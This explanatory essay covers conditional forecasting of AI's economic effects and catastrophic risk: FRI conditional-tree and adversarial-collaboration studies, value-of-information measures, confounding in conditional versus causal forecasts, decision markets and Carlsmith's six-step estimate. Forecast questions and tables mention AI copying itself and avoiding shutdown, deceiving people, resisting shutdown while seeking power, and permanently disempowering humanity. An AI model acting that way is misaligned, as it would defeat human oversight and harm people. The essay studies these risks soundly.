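Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of the economists' fitted distributions were incoherent, and the researchers left them out. For example, suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects growth in that scenario to be 3 points above their overall average. That gap alone should contribute 0.3 × 3² = 2.7 to the variance of their unconditional forecast. If that forecast has a standard deviation of only 1 point, its variance is 1, so the merged class would need a negative variance.

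This objection is more serious than you would expect from the number of missing answers. A forecast is more likely to fail in this way if the person gives rapid progress a high chance and expects it to change growth a lot. These people's growth forecasts depend most on the class of AI progress, so leaving them out probably makes the class look less important than it is. Karger and colleagues point out that the fitted curves may be at fault rather than the respondents' beliefs, in which case the excluded answers may have been sensible.

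Two economists may both forecast growth under "rapid progress" while one imagines AI that barely qualifies and the other imagines something far more powerful. If their forecasts differ for that reason, they disagree about AI progress, but the method counts this as a disagreement about effects. In an extreme case, all the economists could agree that the weaker system would bring 3% growth and the stronger one 6%, and the method would still count their entire disagreement under "rapid progress" as one about effects.

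The researchers discuss this problem and reply that, in the written explanations, people who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. That answers the worry that respondents imagined completely different mixtures of abilities. It is weaker evidence about how far beyond the threshold they imagined AI going, and the researchers acknowledge that differences there could add some noise.

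The problem is worse for the 2050 forecasts, because the classes stop at 2030. If two economists disagree about how much AI will improve after that, any resulting difference in their forecasts counts as disagreement about effects. The 39.7% for participation in 2050 may therefore include disagreement about AI progress as well as about economics.

### When would Cunningham be right?

The contribution of the weights grows with the square of the gap in growth between the classes. On the study's figures, rapid progress would have to add about seven percentage points to growth, instead of one, for disagreement about the weights to matter as much as disagreement within classes does now. So whether disagreement about the speed of AI progress matters more than disagreement about its effects depends partly on how large people expect those effects to be.

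Some people do expect such large effects, but few of them appear to have taken part. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed the most extreme views in the AI industry, and that "rapid progress" may be milder than what people with those views expect. They also showed respondents charts of past economic data, which may have drawn the forecasts towards historical rates and made the gap between the classes too small.

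Cunningham's explanation could therefore hold for the published dispute, in which AI adds 0.07 points to growth in one model and 30 in another, even if most of the surveyed economists disagree about something else. For example, two forecasters who both expect rapid progress to add eight points to growth, but put its probability at 10% and 60%, will differ by four points in their overall forecasts. They agree about the economics, so only evidence about AI progress could bring their forecasts together.

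## Which earlier events would most change a forecast?

We may not know until 2100 whether AI causes a catastrophe this century, so forecasters who want better estimates sooner have to watch for earlier events. An *indicator event* is one whose occurrence or absence would change the forecast of a later outcome. Conditional questions help forecasters find such events. A forecaster estimates how likely the event is, and how likely the later outcome is if the event happens and if it doesn't. If the outcome is equally likely either way, the event isn't worth watching for this purpose.

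### How much is an answer worth?

The *value of information* of a question is how much learning its answer can be expected to improve a forecast. It can be measured with the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the average score over many forecasts is their mean squared error.

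Suppose, with invented numbers, that a later outcome has a 10% chance. An indicator event has a 20% chance, and the outcome's chance is 30% if the indicator occurs and 5% if it doesn't. The forecaster's expected scores are:

- **Without the answer** (forecast 10%): 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09
- **If the indicator occurs** (forecast 30%): 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21
- **If it doesn't occur** (forecast 5%): 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475

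The expected score after learning the answer is 0.2 × 0.21 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.08. The value of information is therefore 0.01, or 11% of what the forecaster would gain from knowing the outcome itself. The forecaster becomes less certain in the 20% of cases where the indicator occurs and more certain in the rest.

The 0.01 is also the average squared change in the forecast, 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.05². This average is large only for events that have a reasonable chance of happening and would change the forecast a lot. For an event with a 1% chance of happening that would raise the forecast from 10% to 60%, it is about 0.0025, a quarter as much.

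By the law of total probability, the possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the present one. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that raises their forecast to 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a logarithmic measure instead, because its participants often give very small probabilities. For a change from probability p to probability q, the measure is

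D = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

The value of a question is the average of D over its two answers, weighted by their probabilities. A change from 15% to 18% counts 900 times as much as a change from 0.1% to 0.2% on the Brier score, and about nine times as much on the logarithmic measure. The institute then divides this value by the most the forecaster could learn, to compare people who start with very different probabilities. The indicator in the example scores about 14% of this maximum.

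### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's first test of a method for finding indicators of AI risk. A conditional tree starts with the present and branches according to whether an indicator occurs. It may branch again for later indicators, and each branch ends with the chance of the final outcome. In this study the outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the researchers defined extinction as a population below 5,000.

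Researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the person's probability of extinction. The person then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise that probability a lot. They chose one and gave a new forecast that assumed it had happened. Most interviews continued to a second event around 2050, and some to a third around 2070. On average, assuming an event had happened nearly doubled the expert's estimate of the risk.

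The researchers then turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions, though they didn't finish wording all of them. One expert worried that AI would exclude many people from decisions about their own lives. The resulting question covers several possible events by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question. The researchers used these ratings and those of colleagues standing in for the experts to choose a shorter list for more careful forecasts, which took about 20 minutes per question. The same superforecasters answered the full list, and 11 experts answered three or six questions each. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25%, and the experts put it at 16.8%.

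The table shows the average value of some of the questions as a percentage of the maximum. *Alignment* means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI locks many people out of banking, voting, travel or similar | 3.6% | 1.3% |
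| By 2050, developers try to shut down a costly AI that seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2030, specialists expect extinction-level pathogens to become feasible and cheap | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| By 2070, AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, no AI is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Questions about visible harm were the most informative for the superforecasters, while the two that scored highest for the experts were about alignment. The last question, about the absence of aligned AI, raised the experts' estimates by half on average and lowered the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this absence as a sign that nobody had built AI that capable.

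The ranking is fragile because it rests on so few people. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant within either group. One superforecaster accounts for most of the 3.6% for AI locking people out. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their extinction forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of their total extinction risk therefore came from futures where this happened, and the question scored 25% of the maximum for them. It averaged about 0.5% for the other seven.

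For the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' quick and careful ratings had a correlation of 0.03. In the quick round, all of them gave a question about AI revenue no value, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the careful round. The correlation for later questions was 0.99, but a single extreme rating put the same question first in both rounds, and agreement on most of the others was weak.

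Seven superforecasters also completed a full tree for four of the most informative events, with a forecast for each of the 16 combinations. By then their average forecast of the chance of extinction had risen to 0.94%. It would be about ten times as high if all four events happened, and about a third as high if none did. Forecasts for single events aren't enough to calculate these numbers, because two events may carry the same information. If two events always occur together and learning about either one is worth 0.01, learning about both is still worth only 0.01.

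### Were the questions better than existing ones?

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular ones from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The superforecasters rated nine of the interview questions above all ten platform questions. Among questions with deadlines up to 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. For questions with later deadlines the ratio was eleven, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

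The platform questions included whether AI could make a full-length film or beat a top chess player. People presumably chose them because they were interesting, not because the answers would help much in forecasting extinction. The result is not very surprising, but it shows that a question's popularity is a poor guide to which events to watch when forecasting extinction.

The factor of nine also depends on the one superforecaster described above. Replacing that answer with the average of the other seven reduces the factor to roughly six. The filtering probably contributed as well. The researchers included two interview questions picked at random from those with poor early ratings, and the superforecasters scored them at 0.02% and 0.26%, below the best platform questions. It might be cheaper to collect many questions from any source and have forecasters filter them, but this study didn't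 test that.

### Eight weeks of disagreement

Indicators could also help people with opposing views agree on what evidence would settle their dispute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to do this in April and May 2023. A version of the study later appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

The researchers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, helped find the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants debated online and in moderated calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

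The final outcome participants forecast was an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small convergence came from outside the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to AI after GPT-4's release.

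Both groups could summarise the other side's main arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. But the researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly, and people who have held a view for years may need more than eight weeks to change it.

The participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas for indicators. They made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four more carefully worded questions. These are the median answers for five of the events, all with a deadline of 2030:

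| Event | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
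| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% |
| Technology that could cause extinction advances | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |

The most informative 2030 question for each group was whether people it trusted would change their minds. That makes sense, because those people would presumably have a good reason. But the question gives poor early warning, because somebody must first notice the evidence that changes their minds.

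In both groups, the median participant expected the answers to six of the questions to provide no information about the likelihood of catastrophe. These included whether American economic growth would average more than 4% up to 2030, whether AI would write published academic articles and popular apps by itself, and whether the government would require tests of AI models before release. Some of these events would matter a great deal for other reasons.

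### Why didn't the indicators close the gap?

The researchers also calculated how much each answer would reduce the disagreement between pairs of participants. One of the best questions was whether evaluators, such as the organisation now called METR, would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair, the answer would reduce the expected gap by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

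The table shows why this is so little. The concerned group puts the chance of the finding at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 1%. If a typical sceptic accepted the 25% but kept their own conditional forecasts, their estimate of the risk would rise only to 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. Most of the gap comes from the groups' different conditional forecasts, as it does with the economists' growth forecasts.

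Concerned and sceptical participants may imagine different events when they answer the same question. A concerned participant may picture an AI that resists a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures one that just meets the technical criteria. Detailed wording reduces this problem but makes the questions slower to write and answer.

Part of the dispute is about events so far off that no indicator before 2030 could provide much evidence about them. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups saw similar chances (40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics) of a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction and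 large falls in population or well-being.

The Forecasting Research Institute argues that a single question is unlikely to resolve a large disagreement, because people who thought one event would settle the matter would probably disagree less already. This is plausible, but there could be exceptions. Two people could agree that AI is very dangerous if it causes explosive growth and safe if it doesn't, and disagree only about whether the growth will happen. Learning whether it happens would then remove nearly all of their disagreement. The 22 participants did not find a question like that.

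Questions can also be more useful to individuals than to groups. The median person's own best question was worth 5% of the maximum in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics, far more than any 2030 question was typically worth to a whole group. Picking the highest of 37 uncertain ratings for each person exaggerates this difference, but people do seem to connect events differently. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the example of someone who thinks that governments' general competence determines how they handle every crisis. This person can tell from one crisis how the next will go, while someone who judges each crisis separately needs to see both. The essay suggests having people forecast on each other's trees as well as their own.

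### Scoring a forecast when its condition may never hold

As with the LEAP panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress, nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true. If the indicator in the first example doesn't occur, a forecaster who had said 90% instead of 30% would do equally well.

This doesn't remove the incentive to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome has a chance q if the condition holds, and answers x. If the organiser cancels the question when the condition fails, the expected penalty is the usual one for squared error, multiplied by the chance of the condition:

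P(condition) × [q × (1 − q) + (x − q)²]

The best answer is still q, but the expected penalty for a mistake is smaller. If the condition has a 2% chance, an answer that is 20 percentage points off adds an average penalty of 0.02 × 0.2² = 0.0008, compared with 0.04 on an ordinary question. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore does better to spend time on other questions, although unlikely conditions often matter most to planners.

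An organiser could multiply the scores of such questions by 50 to restore the incentive, but then the one forecast in 50 that gets scored would count heavily, and luck would matter more. Paying people for their time, as the institute did in the collaboration, avoids this but doesn't reward accuracy. With many questions, an organiser can at least score the branches that occur. If 50 separate conditions each have a 10% chance, about five should come true. The organiser can use the scores on those five to judge whether a forecaster is good at conditional questions in general, even if a particular question is never tested.

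Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check, because the outcome won't be known until 2100 and nobody would be left to score them if extinction occurred. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate. Many of their participants also gave incoherent answers at first, assigning a higher probability to the indicator and extinction both occurring than to extinction occurring at all, and the survey software asked them to try again.

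Correcting such errors matters for measuring the value of information. Suppose someone first gives an outcome a 10% chance, then thinks about an indicator and gives the outcome a 13% chance whether or not the indicator occurs. The essay on conditional forecasting would count this change as a sign that the question is informative. Thinking about the question was useful, but waiting for the answer would not be, because the forecast is 13% either way.

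### Have forecasters changed their minds as they said they would?

A forecaster who says that an event would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% is also predicting their own future opinion. McCaslin and colleagues propose testing such predictions by asking the participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved. Most of the collaboration's questions also have deadlines in 2030, so the main test hasn't happened yet and there is little evidence so far.

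Several concerned participants in the collaboration lowered their forecasts as the public and governments started to take AI risk more seriously. Yet on a question about public concern, the group's median forecast was higher if concern grew (25%) than if it didn't (21%). This suggests that people may react differently to an event than they expect to. The comparison is loose, though, because the medians combine different people's forecasts and the question probably described a much larger shift than the one participants had seen, since both groups gave it a 5% chance.

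Forecasters can say that an event raises the risk in one version of a question and lowers it in another. In their ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group put the risk at 37% if AI caused a series of increasingly deadly disasters, well above their usual estimate. On a more carefully worded version of the question, they put it at 17%, below their usual estimate. A disaster could raise the estimate by showing that AI is dangerous, or lower it by frightening governments into acting. When a reader asked why the experts in the trees study expected a warning to raise the risk, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that those experts may not have expected AI locking people out to provoke a useful response.

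Forecasters also change their forecasts for reasons other than the events they were asked about. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the superforecasters in the trees study roughly quadrupled their extinction forecasts, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. This was a larger increase than the group, on average, had expected from evidence that a leading company's AI had deceived people. The cause may have been news about AI or just thinking through 16 scenarios.

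At least one nearer event, AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 mathematical olympiad, happened much sooner than forecasters expected. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had predicted it for 2035 and experts for 2030.

The sceptics' own conditional forecasts suggest that this needn't change their view of the risk much. On a related question, their median estimate of the risk was 0.12% if AI solved new mathematical problems and 0.10% if it didn't. But each of those forecasts is conditional on a single event, and several surprises in the same direction would be a reason to doubt the assumptions behind all of a forecaster's estimates, including the conditional ones.

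## Does a conditional forecast show what an action would cause?

An event can be a good warning sign of something without causing it. In the 2023 collaboration between AI sceptics and people concerned about AI, the median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 1% if superforecasters changed their minds by 2030 and at 0.02% if they didn't. This fifty-fold difference doesn't mean that preventing superforecasters from changing their minds would reduce the risk.

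It is easier to mistake a conditional forecast for a causal one when the condition is something a government can choose, such as a pause in AI development. P(Y | X) is the chance of Y given the news that X happened. A government deciding whether to do X needs the chance of Y if it brings X about, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as P(Y | do(X)). The two probabilities can differ so much that a helpful policy looks harmful in the conditional forecast.

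### A pause that looks harmful

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the AI systems under development are dangerous. Governments are fairly good at noticing danger, so there is an 80% chance they pause development if the systems are dangerous and a 10% chance if they aren't. A pause halves the risk of catastrophe in both cases, from 30% to 15% if the systems are dangerous and from 1% to 0.5% if they aren't.

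For a forecaster, news of a pause is evidence that AI is dangerous. The overall chance of a pause is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%, and AI is dangerous in 16 of those 24 percentage points. News of a pause therefore raises the chance that AI is dangerous from 20% to 67%, while news that there will be no pause lowers it to about 5%.

| | Chance that AI is dangerous | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
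| Given the news of a pause | 66.7% | 10.2% |
| Given the news of no pause | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| If someone imposes a pause regardless of the danger | 20% | 3.4% |
| If someone prevents a pause regardless of the danger | 20% | 6.8% |

The conditional forecasts of 10.2% with a pause and 2.5% without one are correct, and an insurer who reads about a pause should raise their estimate from 4.4% to 10.2%. But a minister who compared the two forecasts would think that a pause quadruples the risk, when it actually halves it.

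With D for dangerous AI, the two calculations are:

P(Y | X) = P(D | X) × P(Y | X, D) + P(not D | X) × P(Y | X, not D)

P(Y | do(X)) = P(D) × P(Y | X, D) + P(not D) × P(Y | X, not D)

The two forecasts differ only in their weights. The conditional forecast uses the chance of danger after the news of a pause, and the causal forecast uses the chance before that news, because imposing a pause doesn't change whether AI was dangerous to begin with. Statisticians call D a *confounder*, a factor that affects both the action and the outcome.

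The second formula gives the right answer here because D is the only confounder. A real pause would have many confounders, and some would make the pause look better than it is. For example, if the countries that pause AI development also tend to have competent regulators, some of the pause's apparent benefit in a conditional forecast is due to the regulators.

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because a 20% forecast of an event gives a decision-maker little information about whether a particular action would change that probability. But the 10.2% and 2.5% forecasts above also came from conditional questions.

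### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The institute then asked how their estimates would change in 13 scenarios about what language models could do, and how they would change again if governments and companies took precautions.

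The median expert gave these annual chances:

| Condition | Chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The 1.5% forecast doesn't show that an AI system's skill at troubleshooting would itself make an epidemic five times as likely. A forecaster who learns that AI matches the best virologists will presumably also expect the AI to be better at planning, finding information and many other tasks. If a company removed the troubleshooting skill and left the rest, the risk might fall by much less than 1.2 points.

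Most participants expected AI to meet this condition only after 2030, but by April 2025 the institute and the research group SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team. Someone who took the survey literally would then have raised their forecast to 1.5%.

A later survey by the institute suggests that forecasters didn't raise their estimates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median was 0.3% again, although o3 had already passed the test and the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. This is weak evidence about how anyone changed their mind, because the respondents were not the same people as before and the middle half of their answers ran from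 0.005% to 1%. Forecasters may also have learned other things by then that lowered their estimates.

The forecasts with safeguards are closer to causal estimates. The 1.25% and 0.4% forecasts both assume that AI enables half of non-experts to make the virus, so differences in that ability can't explain the drop. But countries don't adopt screening laws at random. If they usually act after a near miss, the 0.4% also reflects the higher risk that the near miss revealed, and the drop understates how much the laws help. If the laws mostly come from governments that are also good at containing outbreaks, the drop overstates their effect. The survey results don't show which possibility the experts had in mind, or whether they ignored the reasons for adopting the safeguards.

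### Asking for the effect of a policy

Karger and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in their survey of economists and AI experts. They described six policies that the United States might adopt by the end of 2026 and asked how each would affect growth and labour-force participation. They told respondents to consider each policy in isolation and to set aside the political or other conditions under which the country might adopt it.

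The economists' median forecasts for 2030 were mostly small:

- **Retraining support** for displaced workers would add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth and 0.5 points to participation.
- **A "Manhattan Project for AI"**, costing about $120 billion a year, would add 0.2 to 0.3 points to growth, depending on whether respondents assumed rapid AI progress.
- **A federal job guarantee** would raise participation by one to two points, again depending on AI progress.
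- **A universal basic income** of $1,000 a month would lower participation by two points and leave growth unchanged.

They expected no effect on either measure from more generous unemployment insurance or a tax on AI companies' electricity use.

The instruction to ignore political conditions mattered because many respondents thought that rapid AI progress would eventually make safety-net policies more likely. If governments introduced a basic income mainly when AI had already put people out of work, participation would be lower in worlds with a basic income even if the policy had no effect on work. The 2026 deadline reduces this problem because Congress can't respond in 2026 to layoffs in 2029, though it could respond to early signs of them.

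However, the survey worded its questions as conditional forecasts. It asked what growth and participation would be if none of the policies were implemented, and then if exactly one was. A respondent who forgot the instruction could have answered an ordinary conditional question without noticing. The researchers also asked how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress would be if the government launched the Manhattan Project, but that question didn't remind respondents to ignore the government's reasons for launching it. A government might launch such a project because AI was already improving quickly, and the answers would then overstate how much the money speeds up AI.

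The same difficulty affects comparisons between the survey's scenarios. The economists' median forecast of participation in 2050 was 59.2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 55.0% if it is rapid. Karger and colleagues converted the gap into about ten million lost jobs, which they attribute to AI in their abstract. In a footnote, they warn that worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in other ways too, so the gap isn't "a cleanly identified causal effect of AI capabilities alone". For example, heavy investment might produce both rapid AI progress and a different labour market.

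The LEAP panel's forecasts of catastrophe call for the same caution. Its median expert put the risk by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, but this doesn't show that slowing AI down would prevent four-fifths of the risk. Rapid progress might often come from an arms race that also makes developers careless. Part of the gap would then be due to the arms race, and a government that slowed research without ending the race would reduce the risk by less than four-fifths. A long recession might also slow AI down, with quite different effects on safety from those of a treaty, and a government can't learn from the two forecasts which kind of slowdown would help.

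### Decision markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price estimates the event's probability. A *decision market* has a separate set of contracts for each action that a government or company might take. The organiser cancels the trades and returns the money for any action not taken, so each price is a forecast conditional on its action.

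The economist Robin Hanson has proposed *futarchy*, a system of government that uses conditional markets. Legislators would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law if market prices clearly showed that traders expected welfare to be higher with it than without it. In the conference talk *Designing Conditional Markets and Futarchy*, kas.eth and Hanson (2024) presented conditional markets as a way to predict the results of possible decisions, but acknowledged that important design questions remain open.

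Critics object that prices in decision markets reflect correlations as well as the effects of a decision. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* compares these markets with studies of vitamin D. People with high levels of the vitamin are less likely to die, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. A trader who thinks the vitamin does nothing should still pay much less for a bet that someone will die if the bet counts only when that person has a high level.

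*Prediction Markets are Confounded (2015)* makes the same point with an imaginary American election. The chance of a nuclear attack on the country is 2/7 whichever candidate someone puts in office, but the probability of an attack conditional on a candidate winning differs between the candidates. This is a good test of any method for estimating effects, because a method that finds an effect where there is none can't be trusted to estimate real effects correctly.

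In the pause example, a contract that pays $1 if there is a catastrophe should cost about 10 cents in the market conditional on a pause and 2.5 cents in the market conditional on no pause. A government that chose the option with the lower price would reject a policy that halves the risk.

The objection is weaker if the government bases its decision only on the final prices. Hidden danger could then affect the decision only through what traders know, and if the final prices already reflect all of that knowledge, the decision reveals nothing more about the danger. But governments have secret intelligence and would probably keep the right to overrule a market, so traders would have to consider what the government must have known to choose a pause.

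### When honest forecasts don't pay

Even without confounding, forecasters might have a reason to lie. Suppose a government will choose whichever of two safety programmes has the higher forecast chance of success. An expert believes programme A has a 60% chance and programme B has a 10% chance. The government pays the expert more the smaller the squared error of the forecast for the programme it chooses.

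If the expert is honest, the government chooses A, and the expert's expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the expert claims that A has only a 5% chance, the government chooses B. The expected penalty for an honest 10% on B is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and nobody tests the false forecast for A. The expert can therefore expect a lower penalty by lying, even though the lie leads the government to choose an option that will probably fail.

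Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied the decision rule of choosing the action with the highest forecast chance of success. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule gives a single expert the right incentives under this decision rule, but they constructed an asymmetric one that does. They found no scoring rule that works for a market with several traders, because a trader can always gain by exaggerating.

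Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, worked out what a decision-maker would have to do instead. Strict incentives for honesty require every action to have some chance of being chosen, which researchers call *full support*. The government could, for example, choose the programme with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. It then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the programme it chose. If φ is that probability and S is the expected score for that programme, the expected payment is

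φ(A) × S(A) / φ(A) + φ(B) × S(B) / φ(B) = S(A) + S(B).

The probabilities cancel, so the expert can't gain by influencing the choice. An honest expert now expects a total penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Claiming 5% for A would add (0.60 − 0.05)², or about 0.30, to that penalty. *Securities Based Decision Markets (2021)* explains that the expected payoff is the same as in a separate market for each action, and that forecasters only need to trust that every action has some chance of being chosen.

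To keep the forecasts honest, the government must sometimes do what it believes is worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets (2023)* calls this inefficient and proposes using forecasts of a proxy instead. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment (2021)* notes that random choices would be awkward for construction projects and loans, though it offers a counterpoint to the requirement for random choices in lending.

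A government seems even less likely to follow a random draw if that means rejecting an AI pause it thinks is necessary. If forecasters expect the government to break its promise to follow the draw in that situation, the promise gives them no reason to be honest.

### Getting closer to the causal answer

Random choice can also remove confounding, but only if the forecast is conditional on the choice being random. Suppose that in the pause example governments decide by coin toss 10% of the time and otherwise behave as before. The ordinary conditional forecasts hardly improve, at 8.9% given a pause and 2.8% given none, because most pauses still happen in response to danger. But a forecaster who assumes that the decision was made by coin toss should answer 3.4% given a pause and 6.8% given none, because the result of the toss gives no information about AI. A market on those questions would have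 the right prices, but organisers would have to cancel the trades in the 90% of cases where no coin was tossed.

Forecasters can also use more specific conditions. If the question specifies that AI is dangerous, the forecasts are 15% with a pause and 30% without one, which shows the true effect. In practice, a question can specify only what people can observe, which may not be enough to show that effect. Suppose a public test of whether AI is dangerous is right 90% of the time in either case, and that governments know more than the test shows and pause with the same probabilities as before. If the test indicates danger, the forecasts are 14.2% given a pause and 10.7% given none. The pause still looks harmful, even though imposing one after that result would cut the risk from 21.1% to 10.5%.

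Adding conditions can also hide part of an action's effect. If a question compares futures with and without a pause but assumes AI is equally capable in 2035 in both, it leaves out much of what a pause is supposed to change. Conditions should generally describe the situation before the decision.

Asking for the effect directly, as Karger and colleagues did, is much easier than running a lottery. The question could ask people to imagine that a coin toss decides whether there is a pause. Nobody can score their estimates of the effect, because only one of the two futures will happen. But a survey could also ask for ordinary conditional forecasts, and a large difference between the two sets of answers would show that respondents treat the decision itself as evidence about the world. It could also ask for the probabilities behind both forecasts. In the pause example, these are the chance of danger,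 the chance of a pause with and without danger, and the level of risk in each of the four cases. Anyone could then calculate both kinds of forecast and see where people disagree.

Researchers can test parts of a causal forecast with experiments. The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected accompanied a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which randomly gave some of 153 novices access to mid-2025 language models and limited the others to the internet. Over eight weeks, 5.2% of the novices with AI completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%. Because access was assigned randomly, differences in talent or motivation between people who choose to use AI and people who don't couldn't bias the comparison.

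The forecasters then considered a repeat of the trial with newer models in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak in 2028 was 0.7% in that case, up from 0.3%. The trial would measure how AI affects novices' success in a laboratory, but estimating the chance of an outbreak from that result is still an ordinary conditional forecast. The result would also be evidence of how capable the newer models are at everything else.

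## What happens when a forecast is a chain of conditional steps?

Most accounts of an AI catastrophe involve several events in a row, and a forecaster can estimate them one at a time. The forecaster gives the chance of the first event, then the chance of each later one assuming that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies. For three steps the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B).

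The chance that A, B and C all happen is the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given both. This rule comes from applying the definition of conditional probability twice, so it holds whether or not the steps are related. If A has a 50% chance, B has a 60% chance once A has happened, and C has a 70% chance once both have, the chance of all three is 21%.

Critics of such forecasts doubt that people can supply the right conditional probabilities, or that the outcome requires every step. They rarely dispute the rule that the probabilities should be multiplied.

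### Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The report concerns AI that makes and carries out plans, understands what it could do with more power, and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy. In the table, "aligned" means that such an AI wouldn't seek power in ways people didn't intend.

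In 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave their own probabilities for the same steps. Each number assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AI | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
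| Misaligned AI seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |

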